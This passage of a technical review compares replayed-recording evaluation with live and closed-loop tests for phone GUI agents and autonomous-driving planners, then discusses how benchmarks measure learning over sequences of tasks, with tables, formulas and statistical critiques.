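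| – with imitation of recordings | 56.1 | 13.2 | 21.7 |
| – with offline reinforcement learning | 59.0 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| – with semi-online reinforcement learning | 66.8 | 23.3 | 30.4 |
| – with imitation, then semi-online learning (UI-S1-7B) | 68.2 | 24.4 | 34.0 |

The results for AgentCPM-GUI-8B are the strongest evidence for SOP. The agent completes fewer than half as many live tasks as UI-S1-7B, and its SOP score is correspondingly low. Its step accuracy in replay is slightly higher than UI-S1-7B's, so a developer who relied on replay would think the two agents about equally good.

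The strongest evidence against using SOP to predict live success is Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has a slightly lower SOP score than the agent trained by offline reinforcement learning but completes twice as many live tasks. The 15.8-point gap in live success is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A larger model may be better at finding other routes or recovering from mistakes, neither of which affects SOP, but the data do not establish that this is the reason.

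Nearly all of SOP's measured advantage over AndroidControl replay comes from Lu and colleagues' two best agents, which were trained with a method that closely resembles SOP. During training, an agent works through AndroidControl recordings with its own output in its history and earns rewards for matching the recorded actions. The researchers also used SOP results to choose several training settings. Without these two agents, R² over the remaining seven is about 0.45 for SOP and 0.43 for replay. The two agents did perform well live, as their SOP scores predicted, so those scores do not merely reflect practice on a similar task. However, seven or nine agents are too few for a precise estimate.

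The SOP score can also fail to fall when training makes an agent worse. Lu and colleagues inserted another model's reasoning into the history whenever the agent in training made a mistake. With 1,000 training examples and unlimited insertions, the SOP score was 22.6, compared with 22.3 without insertions, but live success was 24.0% instead of 30.0%. That gap alone could be due to chance, but with 500 examples the SOP score also rose slightly while live success fell from 27.2% to 24.0%.

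### SOEval on six models

SOEval partly tests the same idea with other models and more recordings. Qu and colleagues averaged step accuracy over five sets of recorded tasks and compared the average with AndroidWorld results for six models.

| Model | Replay step accuracy | SOEval step accuracy | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7 | 55.9 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 62.8 | 47.6 |
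| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.7 | 52.0 |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0 | 71.7 | 67.0 |

SOEval has an R² of 0.62 and a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.48 and 0.66 for replay. Qu and colleagues also calculated SOEval progress, a whole-task measure that is more similar to SOP. Its R² was 0.54, well below the 0.934 reported for SOP.

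This is weak evidence that SOEval is better than replay. If the scores were unrelated to live success, a rank correlation of at least 0.77 among six models would still occur about 5% of the time, and one of at least 0.66 about 9% of the time. The three best models differ by about one task in live success, so their order means little. The accompanying chart shows quadratic curves through the points, but the reported R² values are for straight lines. A quadratic curve has three adjustable parameters, so it can fit six points closely and still predict a seventh poorly.

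If we leave out Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model, the comparison reverses, with an R² of 0.65 for SOEval and 0.67 for replay. The SOEval score for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 57.66 in the correlation data and 54.84 in the main comparison. With the lower figure, SOEval's R² falls to 0.54, and SOEval ranks the six models in the same order as replay.

Both scores rank Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct above Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which did slightly better live. The live difference of about five tasks could be chance, but Qu and colleagues found a possible reason for it. When models reason before acting, they choose a wider variety of actions, so a single attempt is less likely to match the recording. With eight attempts at each step, the reasoning models were more likely to match it at least once. A live phone also often allows more than one attempt, because an agent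 can try one menu, go back and try another.

The evidence that the agent's own history affects its choices is much stronger. Qu and colleagues sampled 3,438 recorded steps and had each model attempt every step 512 times under each condition to estimate its probability of choosing the recorded action. Using SOEval's histories mainly helped on steps where the model had been unreliable in replay, such as the later stages of tasks across several apps and purchases where the user had restricted which shop to use. On steps where the model was already reliable, the extra context sometimes distracted it and slightly lowered its accuracy.

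The researchers then replaced varying numbers of recorded steps in the history with the agent's own. GUI-Owl-7B's accuracy rose steadily as they replaced more steps, and replacing recent steps helped most. However, they inserted only steps that the agent had previously got right. The experiment therefore supports keeping an agent's own successful steps in its history, but it doesn't show how the agent would respond to a history that includes its mistakes.

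Qu and colleagues call SOEval a step-level approximation and warn against using it in place of full online evaluation. On the eight models in their main comparison, it raised step accuracy by an average of only 1.7 points over replay. A change that small usually won't alter the ranking unless the models' scores are already close.

### Training with the agent's own history

Lu and colleagues' training experiment better indicates what recorded histories leave out. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in several ways on the same recordings and tested every version live. Offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises each step with the recorded history, raised AndroidWorld success from 14.9% to 15.7%, or about one task. Semi-online learning alone raised it to 30.4%, and to 34.0% when the agent had first learned to imitate the recordings.

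The semi-online method keeps the agent's output in the agent's history while it matches the recording. After a mismatch, the method inserts the recorded action and lets the agent continue, up to a fixed number of times per attempt. The final agent was allowed one correction per attempt. A step earns 0.1 for correct formatting, another 0.4 for the right type of action and another 0.5 for an exact match. Each action also gets partial credit for the rewards that follow it, with the weight halving at every later step. The credit stops at the agent's next mismatch.

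The agent's own history therefore cannot explain all of the improvement. In a smaller experiment with semi-online training, removing credit for later rewards reduced SOP progress from 27.9% to 22.2%. The researchers did not report live results for that comparison, so it's unclear how much of the gain on AndroidWorld came from each change.

The gains also differed between live benchmarks. On AITW-Web, a set of web tasks on a phone, the success rate was 28.8% before training, 19.8% after offline reinforcement learning and 36.3% after semi-online learning. On MiniWob++, which has short tasks on simple web pages, the corresponding rates were 54.0%, 53.3% and 57.6%. Keeping the agent's own history probably matters less when a task needs little information from earlier screens.

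SOP and AndroidControl replay rank the five versions of the 7B model in the same order, and both wrongly place offline reinforcement learning above imitation. But SOP shows the size of the differences between training methods much better than replay does. In replay, offline reinforcement learning achieved 45% of the improvement that semi-online learning did, compared with 14% on SOP and only 5% on AndroidWorld. A team with only the replay results might have considered offline reinforcement learning a reasonable start, even though it had hardly helped.

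### Gains that look larger on a live phone

Other methods also seem to bring larger gains live than in replay, but part of the difference comes from the units in which the gains are reported. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) added a model that scores an agent's candidate actions, using representations trained to predict the next screen. The added model raised success rates, relative to the same agents without it, by up to 11.6% in replay on AndroidControl and up to 47.0% live on AndroidWorld.

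An improvement in step accuracy produces a larger relative improvement in task success. If step accuracy rises from 60% to 67%, a relative gain of about 12%, the chance of getting five independent steps right rises from 7.8% to 13.5%, a relative gain of 74%. A large gap between the two relative gains therefore does not prove that replay underrated the method.

Chen and colleagues trained a reward model, GUI-Shepherd, to evaluate individual actions. When it was used to choose among an agent's candidate actions without further training, the share of replayed steps with the right type of action rose by 4.3 points and live task success rose by 5.1 points. When it supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, the gains were 2.2 points in replay and 7.7 points live. The reinforcement learning gains are harder to interpret because the agent tested in replay was trained on single recorded steps, while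 the one tested live was trained on emulated phones.

### When agents do better live than in replay

An agent's live success rate can also be higher than its replay score. In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on popular Chinese apps, using 109 recorded tasks with 545 steps in total. A replayed task counted as a success only if the agent matched every step. For the live test, the researchers kept the 86 tasks they could run without login problems and had GPT-4o judge whether the agent completed each one.

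| Agent | Replay step accuracy | Replay task success | Live task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

The recorded tasks average five steps, and raising each agent's step accuracy to the fifth power gives 28%, 39% and 42%. Independent errors at each step would thus explain most of the difference between step accuracy and task success in replay.

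Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher live results to the agent's ability to recover from mistakes. On a real phone, it can return to an earlier screen, while in replay one wrong step fails the whole task. This is plausible, but taking other routes to the same goal would also raise the live results. The 23 tasks they dropped may have been harder than the rest, and GPT-4o may have accepted some incomplete attempts.

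The comparison also includes only one agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, that was the same model in live tests and replay. Zeng and colleagues used a version of UItron with additional reinforcement learning for live tests and a version without it for replay. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's gain of 9.6 points is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could account for it even if the tasks and the judge were equally strict.

The result is still in the expected direction. Task success in replay counts only attempts that stay on the recorded path, so it is closer to a lower limit on live success than to an estimate of it. The same is true of SOP's task success, although SOP has the advantage that the agent works from its own history.

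### Recovery, other routes and learning

Neither SOP nor SOEval shows an agent the result of its own mistake. After the agent taps the search icon in the Do Not Disturb task, SOP ends the attempt, and SOEval shows the agent the sound menu instead of the search page. An agent that would recover from the mistake can therefore get the same score as one that would not. SOEval also replaces the mistake with the recorded action in the agent's history.

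Accepting more than one correct path would help with harmless departures from the recorded path. Qu and colleagues point to MobiBench, a 2025 offline benchmark that accounts for multiple paths. But annotators can list only the alternatives they think of, and an agent that takes an unlisted path still needs to see the resulting screen. Recordings also leave out events that depend on the phone's state, such as a sign-in notice that appears in one run but not another.

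A learning agent would also get little feedback on its own mistakes. Under SOP, it would learn which steps it had matched and perhaps that the attempt had ended, but not what its last action did. Under SOEval, its history would look as if it had followed the recording throughout.

An evaluator could add some of the missing screens in advance by carrying out likely wrong actions on a real phone and recording what follows. The agent could then leave the recorded path and try to return. The number of branches grows quickly with each step, so such a test could cover only short departures. Driving researchers have tried a similar approach, called pseudo-simulation, which prepares views from positions near the recorded route.

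## Recorded drives compared with closed-loop driving tests

Driving researchers have been comparing replay with online tests since at least 2018. Some studies include more than a hundred planners (programs that output the path a car should follow), many more than the handful of phone agents used for SOP and SOEval. The planners do not learn during the tests, so the results concern distribution shift and compounding errors, not feedback.

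### How the two tests score a planner

In an open-loop test, the planner receives recorded sensor data up to some moment and outputs a path for the next few seconds. The evaluator compares this path with the one the human driver took, often by the average displacement error:

ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

Here p̂ₜ is the planned position at time t, pₜ is the recorded one, and T is the number of positions compared.

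In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along its planned path for a short time, typically a tenth of a second, and the planner then produces a new plan from the new position. nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, does this in 15-second scenes. Its closed-loop score is a weighted average of scores for progress, safety margins, speed and comfort, multiplied by penalties for causing a collision, leaving the road or driving in the wrong direction. Hitting another vehicle usually reduces the score for the scene to zero.

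Suppose a human driver changes lanes to pass a slow van, and the planner stays behind it. If the lanes are 3.5 metres apart, every planned position after the lane change is at least 3.5 metres from the driver's recorded position, even though following the van is safe. Another planner drifts to the right by 10 centimetres per second. Its average error over a four-second plan is 0.2 metres, but after 15 seconds without correction it would be 1.5 metres off course.

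### Steering error and completed trips

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to steer from camera images in CARLA, a simulator with game-engine graphics. The models differed in training data, network depth and training method, and the researchers tested each at several points during training. An expert program controlled the speed. To measure driving success, the researchers had the models attempt 25 trips in a town and weather absent from the training data.

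The table shows how strongly each offline measure correlated with the share of trips completed, ignoring the sign.

| Offline measure | Correlation with driving success |
|---|---|
| Squared steering error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared steering error, with disturbances added to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Squared steering error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error, forward camera | 0.61 |
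| Wrong choice among left, straight and right, forward camera | 0.65 |
| Error large relative to the correct steering angle, forward camera | 0.64 |

Changing the recordings helped more than changing the formula. The disturbances pushed the expert's car off course, so the recordings included recoveries. The two extra cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, giving roughly the view from a car that had turned the wrong way. Both changes tested the model in situations the expert normally avoids.

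The figures are less precise than they look. Those for each measure exclude the half of the models that scored worst on it, so different rows may describe different models. Results from the same model at several stages of training are not independent evidence. Closed-loop measures can also disagree with each other. The average share of a route completed and the distance driven between infractions had a correlation of only 0.44.

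Codevilla and colleagues also used the offline measures as a developer would, to choose among two to four settings. In 12 such choices, choosing by squared error found the best driver six times, and choosing by relative error found it ten times. Allowing for ties, a random choice would have been right about five times. But some of the best settings led by a single trip out of 25, so even a perfect measure could have missed a few.

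Two of the models had similar prediction errors, but one crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a large, brief steering error in a turn. Such an error can end a trip but hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

### Planners that change places

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that planners with better open-loop scores often drove worse. They tested planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenes and gave each planner the true map and the true positions of other road users. In the closed-loop tests, other vehicles either repeated their recorded movements or reacted to the car ahead. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

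| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learned corrections) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
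| Recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Among the six planners above PDM-Hybrid, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score in reactive traffic is −0.77. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which is more than 20 years old, drives better than every learned planner but has the lowest open-loop score. It follows the centre of a lane and sets its acceleration by the rule

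dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)ᵟ − (s\*/s)²]

where v is its speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the safety margin. The constants a and δ set how strongly it accelerates. When the gap shrinks to s\*, the last term reaches 1 and the car can no longer speed up. IDM may choose a different lane from the human driver, which ruins its open-loop score without causing an accident. PDM-Open, a small network that sees only the route's centreline and the car's recent motion, predicts the human's lane well. When it drives, however, its small errors accumulate until it leaves the road.

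PDM-Hybrid is the clearest evidence that the open-loop score can measure something irrelevant to driving. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. PDM-Hybrid copies those two seconds from PDM-Closed and uses a network to adjust the rest. This doubles the open-loop score from 42 to 84, but the car drives exactly as before. When Dauner and colleagues used the network to adjust the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell to 58.

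The closed-loop results might favour rule-based planners for other reasons. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that the reactive traffic follows a version of IDM, which could give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. But IDM does about as well in replayed traffic, so this cannot explain much of its lead. PDM-Closed simulates 15 candidate paths and chooses among them with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own, so part of its score probably reflects a good fit to the test.

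### Planning with the cameras off

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies nuScenes, a set of recorded drives that many researchers used to compare planners. The paper's simplest model, Ego-MLP, receives the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turning, and a command such as "turn left", but no camera images. VAD and UniAD are much larger systems that use both camera images and the car's motion.

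| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Planned collisions | Planned paths that hit the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect anything, yet its plans moved only about nine centimetres further from the human driver's path on average. Halving the speed it received raised the error to 3.19 metres. VAD evidently relied far more on the car's motion than on the images.

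Predicting a car's path from its recorded motion works partly because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving. The recorded motion also reflects the human driver's decisions. If the driver has started braking for a pedestrian, a model can predict more braking from the deceleration without detecting the pedestrian. If the model were driving, the car would start braking only if the model had detected the pedestrian.

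Li, Yu and colleagues introduced the kerb measure because the usual scores did not count cars leaving the road. UniAD's optional last step, which adjusts the plan to avoid other vehicles, lowered planned collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised kerb collisions from 1.72% to 7.83%. The kerb measure is also flawed, because a car that plans to stay still rarely hits a kerb and so scores well.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing, arguing that it is efficient and that the real problems are the choice of test data and scores. Codevilla and colleagues' results on real dashboard videos support the point about data. Three models predicted the driver's action with 90.0% to 90.4% accuracy on straight roads, but accuracy in turns ranged from 32.4% to 50.7%.

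### NAVSIM's four-second simulation

*NAVSIM* (2024) keeps recorded sensor data but changes both the choice of scenes and the score. For each scene, the evaluator does the following:

1. Give the planner real camera images, and laser scans if it uses them, along with the car's motion and a command to go left, right or straight.
2. Ask once for a four-second plan.
3. Simulate a car following that plan on a simplified map seen from above, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements.
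4. Check the simulated drive for collisions, departures from the road, progress, safety margins and comfort.

The score for a scene is

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP is the car's progress divided by the progress a safe rule-based planner could make, TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close to a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 60% of the possible progress scores (5 × 0.6 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.83, even if it differs from the human's path.

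The researchers removed scenes in which a car could score above 0.8 by holding its speed and direction, and scenes in which the recorded human driver scored below 0.8. This reduced the constant-speed planner's average score from 79% to 22%. On the remaining scenes, a network that used only the car's motion scored 65.6%, while TransFuser, which also used cameras and a laser scanner, scored 84.0%. Better scene selection and a better score can therefore expose planners that rely only on the car's motion, a shortcut that worked on nuScenes, without a closed-loop test.

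The researchers ran 151 planners on 396 nuPlan scenes to check how well NAVSIM's score agreed with closed-loop scores. For each of five types of planner, NAVSIM's score correlated better with closed-loop results than nuPlan's open-loop score did. Agreement improved when they shortened the closed-loop test from 15 seconds to four, which is consistent with NAVSIM missing mistakes that take longer to develop.

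NAVSIM requires one plan per scene, whereas nuPlan requires ten per second, or 150 in a 15-second scene. NAVSIM requires fewer because the planner never revises its plan during the scene. A planner can therefore lose points for the end of a plan that it would have revised on the road, or score well because the test ends before it has to recover from a mistake.

### Pseudo-simulation

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add a test of recovery. Before testing any planner, they prepare camera views from places where the car might be after four seconds:

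1. Choose positions around the human driver's position at that time, up to two metres to either side and at five-metre intervals along the road, within the range that the car could reach by braking or accelerating.
2. Give each position a plausible direction and recent motion, taken from similar human drives, and discard positions that would already break the rules of the test.
3. Build a three-dimensional model of the scene from the recorded images and use it to draw what the car's cameras would see from each remaining position.

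The drawing method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a large number of soft-edged blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints.

The test itself has two stages. In the first, the planner makes a four-second plan from the real images, and a simulation like NAVSIM's produces a score s₁ and an end position x̂. In the second, the planner makes a new plan from each prepared view, which gives the scores s₂ⁱ. The evaluator combines them as

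score = s₁ · Σᵢ wᵢ s₂ⁱ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

where xᵢ is the position of view i and σ² is 0.1. Suppose the first plan ends 0.1 metres from one view and 0.4 metres from another, with no others nearby. If we measure distances in metres, their weights are about 0.95 and 0.45, so they contribute 68% and 32% of the second score. If the planner scores 1 from the nearer view and 0.5 from the other, the second score is 0.84, and a first score of 0.9 gives about 0.76 overall.

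Unlike SOP and SOEval, pseudo-simulation shows roughly where the planner's own mistake would have led, because it gives the most weight to views near the planner's end position. But the car may end up more than two metres from the nearest view, since the views are five metres apart along the road. The planner also gets only one chance to correct itself, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that the test still scores plans that the planner never revises.

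Across 83 planners, pseudo-simulation had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for single-stage simulation. Displacement error and nuPlan's open-loop score barely correlated with the closed-loop score. With only a quarter of the prepared views, pseudo-simulation's correlation stayed above 0.85. However, the 83 planners are variants of only five basic designs, so they may not represent the differences between new systems.

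Those planners, like the ones in NAVSIM's comparison, received true positions and maps instead of images because nuPlan does not generate camera images. The correlations therefore do not test the drawn views. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues tested these with a camera-based planner, LTF. Replacing real images with drawn ones from the same positions lowered its planning score only from 62.3 to 61.0, although it became noticeably worse at recognizing roads and vehicles. From the displaced positions, its planning score was 44.2. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from being off the recorded path, not from flaws in the images.

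Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues count 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop test. The scenes in their correlation study had about 17 prepared views on average, which would mean about 18 plans. The planner can process all the views in parallel, whereas a closed-loop test must run step by step. Preparing a scene takes one to two hours, so 1,000 scenes would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours of computing, but every later planner can reuse the prepared scenes.

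### Traffic that reacts

Closed-loop tests also need other drivers, and recorded ones can behave unrealistically because they don't react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. *NuPlan* (2021) cites earlier work in which traffic's failure to react caused the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation. NAVSIM's score ignores such rear-end collisions, which gives planners little incentive to account for what is behind them.

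Pseudo-simulation and nuPlan's reactive mode use IDM to control other vehicles. These cars keep a safe distance from whatever is ahead in their lane but do not negotiate for space, and Dauner and colleagues consider them unrealistically passive. In an example from *nuPlan-R* (2025), an IDM car at a junction takes the right of way without responding to the tested car. In other scenes from the paper, IDM cars never change lanes or cut in.

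*nuPlan-R* controls the surrounding vehicles with a diffusion model trained on human driving, so they can yield, queue and change lanes. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses another learned model for testing, which selects each vehicle's next movement from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model selects words. Learned traffic can make the test more realistic, but the traffic model's mistakes may affect the scores.

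The choice of traffic can greatly affect a driving score. In Dauner and colleagues' table, the human's recorded path scores 94 in replayed traffic but 80 in reactive traffic, where it scores lower than PDM-Closed. The human was responding to vehicles that now move differently, so a path that was safe on the road can be a bad one in simulation. In NAVSIM's comparison, however, switching to IDM traffic had little effect on the correlation between its score and closed-loop results.

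### Simulated roads and real ones

Newer simulators can show a camera-based planner the results of its own driving at every step. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses HUGSIM, which reconstructs scenes from real images and updates the tested car and the surrounding traffic after each plan. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes AlpaSim, which also generates realistic sensor data while the car drives. These simulators are not limited to a fixed set of views, as pseudo-simulation is, but they must render new images throughout the test.

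The most common closed-loop test for camera-based planners is Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in CARLA. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), its main score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that scores like NAVSIM's can track Bench2Drive results better than displacement error does, but that some planners still rank differently on the two. Open-loop improvements also remain unreliable on difficult events. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a comparison on 28 kinds of events in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%.

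Closed-loop scores also have technical problems. *Comfortably Stuck* found that Bench2Drive's comfort score depends mainly on implementation details and how the evaluator divides a drive into segments. *LaWanle* warns that planners can overfit to CARLA's game-engine images and small number of scripted scenes.

A simulated car can also respond differently from a real one to the same steering or braking command. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) attributes this to the real car's wheelbase, steering ratio, control delays and tyre grip. In simulation, its planner also received a complete overhead view of the surroundings, which a real car's sensors cannot provide. nuPlan likewise gives planners perfect knowledge of nearby objects, so its tests cannot show whether a planner would fail to notice a cyclist on a real road.

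Codevilla and colleagues expected prediction error to be weakly linked to driving performance on real roads too, though not necessarily with the same correlations. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues do not claim that pseudo-simulation predicts performance on real roads. Its correlation of 0.89 measures agreement with nuPlan, and flaws that the two tests share, such as IDM traffic, could raise that figure.

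## Benchmarks that measure improvement over a sequence of tasks

The driving planners stayed the same from one scene to the next. Measuring learning requires an agent that can change and a sequence of tasks that can reveal the change. In each round, the agent receives a task, acts, gets feedback, and updates its memory or weights before the next task. StreamBench (2024), an early benchmark of this kind for language-model agents, presented tasks such as writing database queries one at a time. The only feedback was whether each answer was correct, and the agent's answers did not affect which task came next.

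Benchmarks from 2026 use longer tasks, richer feedback and environments that the agent can change. Scores on them can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to learning, so the choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of tasks.

### Scoring each task before the agent learns from it

For an agent that keeps its lessons in a memory, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, write the update as

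Mₜ₊₁ = Update(Mₜ, xₜ, ŷₜ, fₜ)

where Mₜ is the memory before task t, xₜ is the task, ŷₜ is the agent's answer and fₜ is the feedback. Under test-then-learn scoring, the evaluator scores the answer that the agent produced with Mₜ and only then gives it the feedback. If a travel assistant books a 6.40 flight for a user who never flies before nine, that booking counts as a failure, and the lesson can improve only later scores.

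Let A(t) be 1 if the agent solves task t and 0 if it doesn't. The learning curve plots A(t) over the sequence, usually averaged over blocks of tasks. The cumulative score is the average so far:

Ā(t) = (1/t) · Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ A(i)

Suppose two agents attempt the same 40 tasks, and we count their successes in blocks of ten.

| | Tasks 1–10 | Tasks 11–20 | Tasks 21–30 | Tasks 31–40 | Final cumulative score |
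|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 60% |
| Agent B | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 60% |

After each of four blocks, A's cumulative score is 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, while B's is 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Dong and colleagues compare the final score with the lowest and highest earlier ones. A has recovered 30 points from its lowest score, and B has dropped 30 points from its highest.

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in one part of its benchmark, where agents run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 had nearly the same time-averaged profit, $1,237 and $1,192. This measure averages the running total over all 365 days, so money earned early counts more. But GPT-5.4's earnings rose from $5.69 a day in the first 90 days to $7.67 in the last 90, while Kimi K2.6's fell from $5.89 to $2.86.

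A learning curve covers only the tasks in the sequence. To measure transfer, the evaluator sets aside other tasks, tests the agent on them at intervals and never lets it learn from them. To measure what happens to old lessons, the evaluator returns to earlier tasks after k more updates. Dong and colleagues define two quantities, each averaged over tasks:

Backward transfer(k) = Acc(xₜ; Mₜ₊ₖ) − Acc(xₜ; Mₜ)

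Forgetting(k) = max₀≤ⱼ≤ₖ Acc(xₜ; Mₜ₊ⱼ) − Acc(xₜ; Mₜ₊ₖ)

where Acc(x; M) is 1 if the agent solves task x with memory M and 0 otherwise. If an agent fails a task, solves it five updates later and fails it again after 20, the backward transfer over 20 updates is 0 and the forgetting is 1.

### Higher averages without stable learning

Dong and colleagues ran eight memory methods with two language models on six sets of tasks. Most methods raised average accuracy over the sequence, but their cumulative scores rarely rose steadily, and the gains often did not carry over to held-out tasks. They conclude that a higher average does not necessarily mean that an agent is steadily accumulating useful experience.

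The table shows some of Qwen3-8B's results on APIBench, which tests whether a model can write correct calls to software libraries. The last column gives the change in held-out accuracy over the whole sequence, estimated by fitting a straight line.

| Memory method | Accuracy on the sequence | Final accuracy on held-out tasks | Held-out trend (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 67.8% | – |
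| Dynamic Cheatsheet (rewritten notes) | 71.4% | 67.5% | +1.5 |
| Agent Workflow Memory (saved procedures) | 73.9% | 65.0% | −5.3 |
| G-Memory (a graph of past experience) | 80.8% | 67.5% | −6.4 |
| ExpeL (written lessons), one attempt per task | 70.6% | 66.7% | −5.4 |
| ExpeL, several attempts per task | 82.0% | 73.3% | +7.2 |

G-Memory gained 16 points on the sequence and nothing on the held-out tasks. Test-then-learn scoring tests the agent on each task before it learns from it, so the gain can't be explained by the agent having already seen the answers. Neighbouring tasks may have resembled each other, which would have made recent notes unusually useful. Task order clearly had some effect on APIBench scores, because in 12 of the 16 combinations of method and model, the cumulative score was lowest exactly halfway through. That many low points in the same place are unlikely to be due to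 chance, so the tasks just before the halfway point were probably hard.

The forgetting results are also difficult to interpret because the measure compares the latest attempt with the best one, and more attempts bring more lucky successes. Forgetting generally increased with k, which Dong and colleagues attribute to later updates interfering with earlier lessons. But an agent without any memory that has an independent 60% chance of success on every attempt would also show more forgetting over time, from 24% after two attempts to 39% after five. Running a no-memory agent repeatedly on the same tasks would show how much of the measured forgetting is chance.

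When the agents retried a task immediately after saving the feedback on it, their accuracy often rose by less than five points and sometimes fell. This result is more surprising and doesn't have the same problem.

### Ruling out difficulty, retries and task order

MetaClaw-Bench shows why a learning curve needs a no-memory baseline. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark, which consists of 44 simulated workdays of file editing and questions about workplace rules. The first part has 346 questions over 30 days and gets harder every day. Accuracy often exceeded 50% in the first ten days and was mostly below 30% in the last six, whether or not the agent was learning, so the curves alone would suggest that every agent got worse.

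After failures, the MetaClaw agent writes itself a new instruction, such as to always back up a file before changing it. A fuller version also trains the model's weights. In the first part, Kimi-K2.5 averaged 21.4% without either, 28.3% with written instructions and 40.6% with both. The advantage over the baseline was largest in the middle of the month. GPT-5.2 improved only from 41.1% to 44.0% with written instructions. That gain could be chance, because its standard error is about 3.8 points if we treat the questions as independent. According to the paper's text, instructions left the share of fully correct files unchanged for both models, but its results table shows GPT-5.2 rising from 14.7% to 17.1%.

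The baseline should also get as many attempts and as much computation as the learner. In the APIBench results, allowing ExpeL several attempts per task raised its accuracy on the sequence by 11 points, and some of that gain must come from retrying. This version of ExpeL used 7.4 times as many tokens as the agent without memory, averaged over several sets of tasks.

Retries also complicate the results of *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). The exam has 120 tasks from professional work, each with five assignments of increasing scope. In one task, an engineer's assistant lists the bug fixes in a newer version of a processor design, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a fix, support a security review and write a notice for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next, and it keeps its memory from task to task. With one submission per assignment, the best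 agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of assignments. In a second run, agents received diagnostic feedback after a failure and could resubmit once, and the same agent's score rose to 47.7%. The median gain across 17 combinations of model and agent software was 5.3 percentage points.

That gain combines the effect of feedback with that of a second attempt. An evaluator could separate the two effects by adding a run where the agent resubmits without diagnostic feedback. A second attempt may help even if the work was already correct, because the automatic grader makes mistakes. It agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual criteria, but a submission must meet all of its criteria, about 27 on average. If disagreements were independent, the grader and the humans would agree on every criterion in about 42% of submissions.

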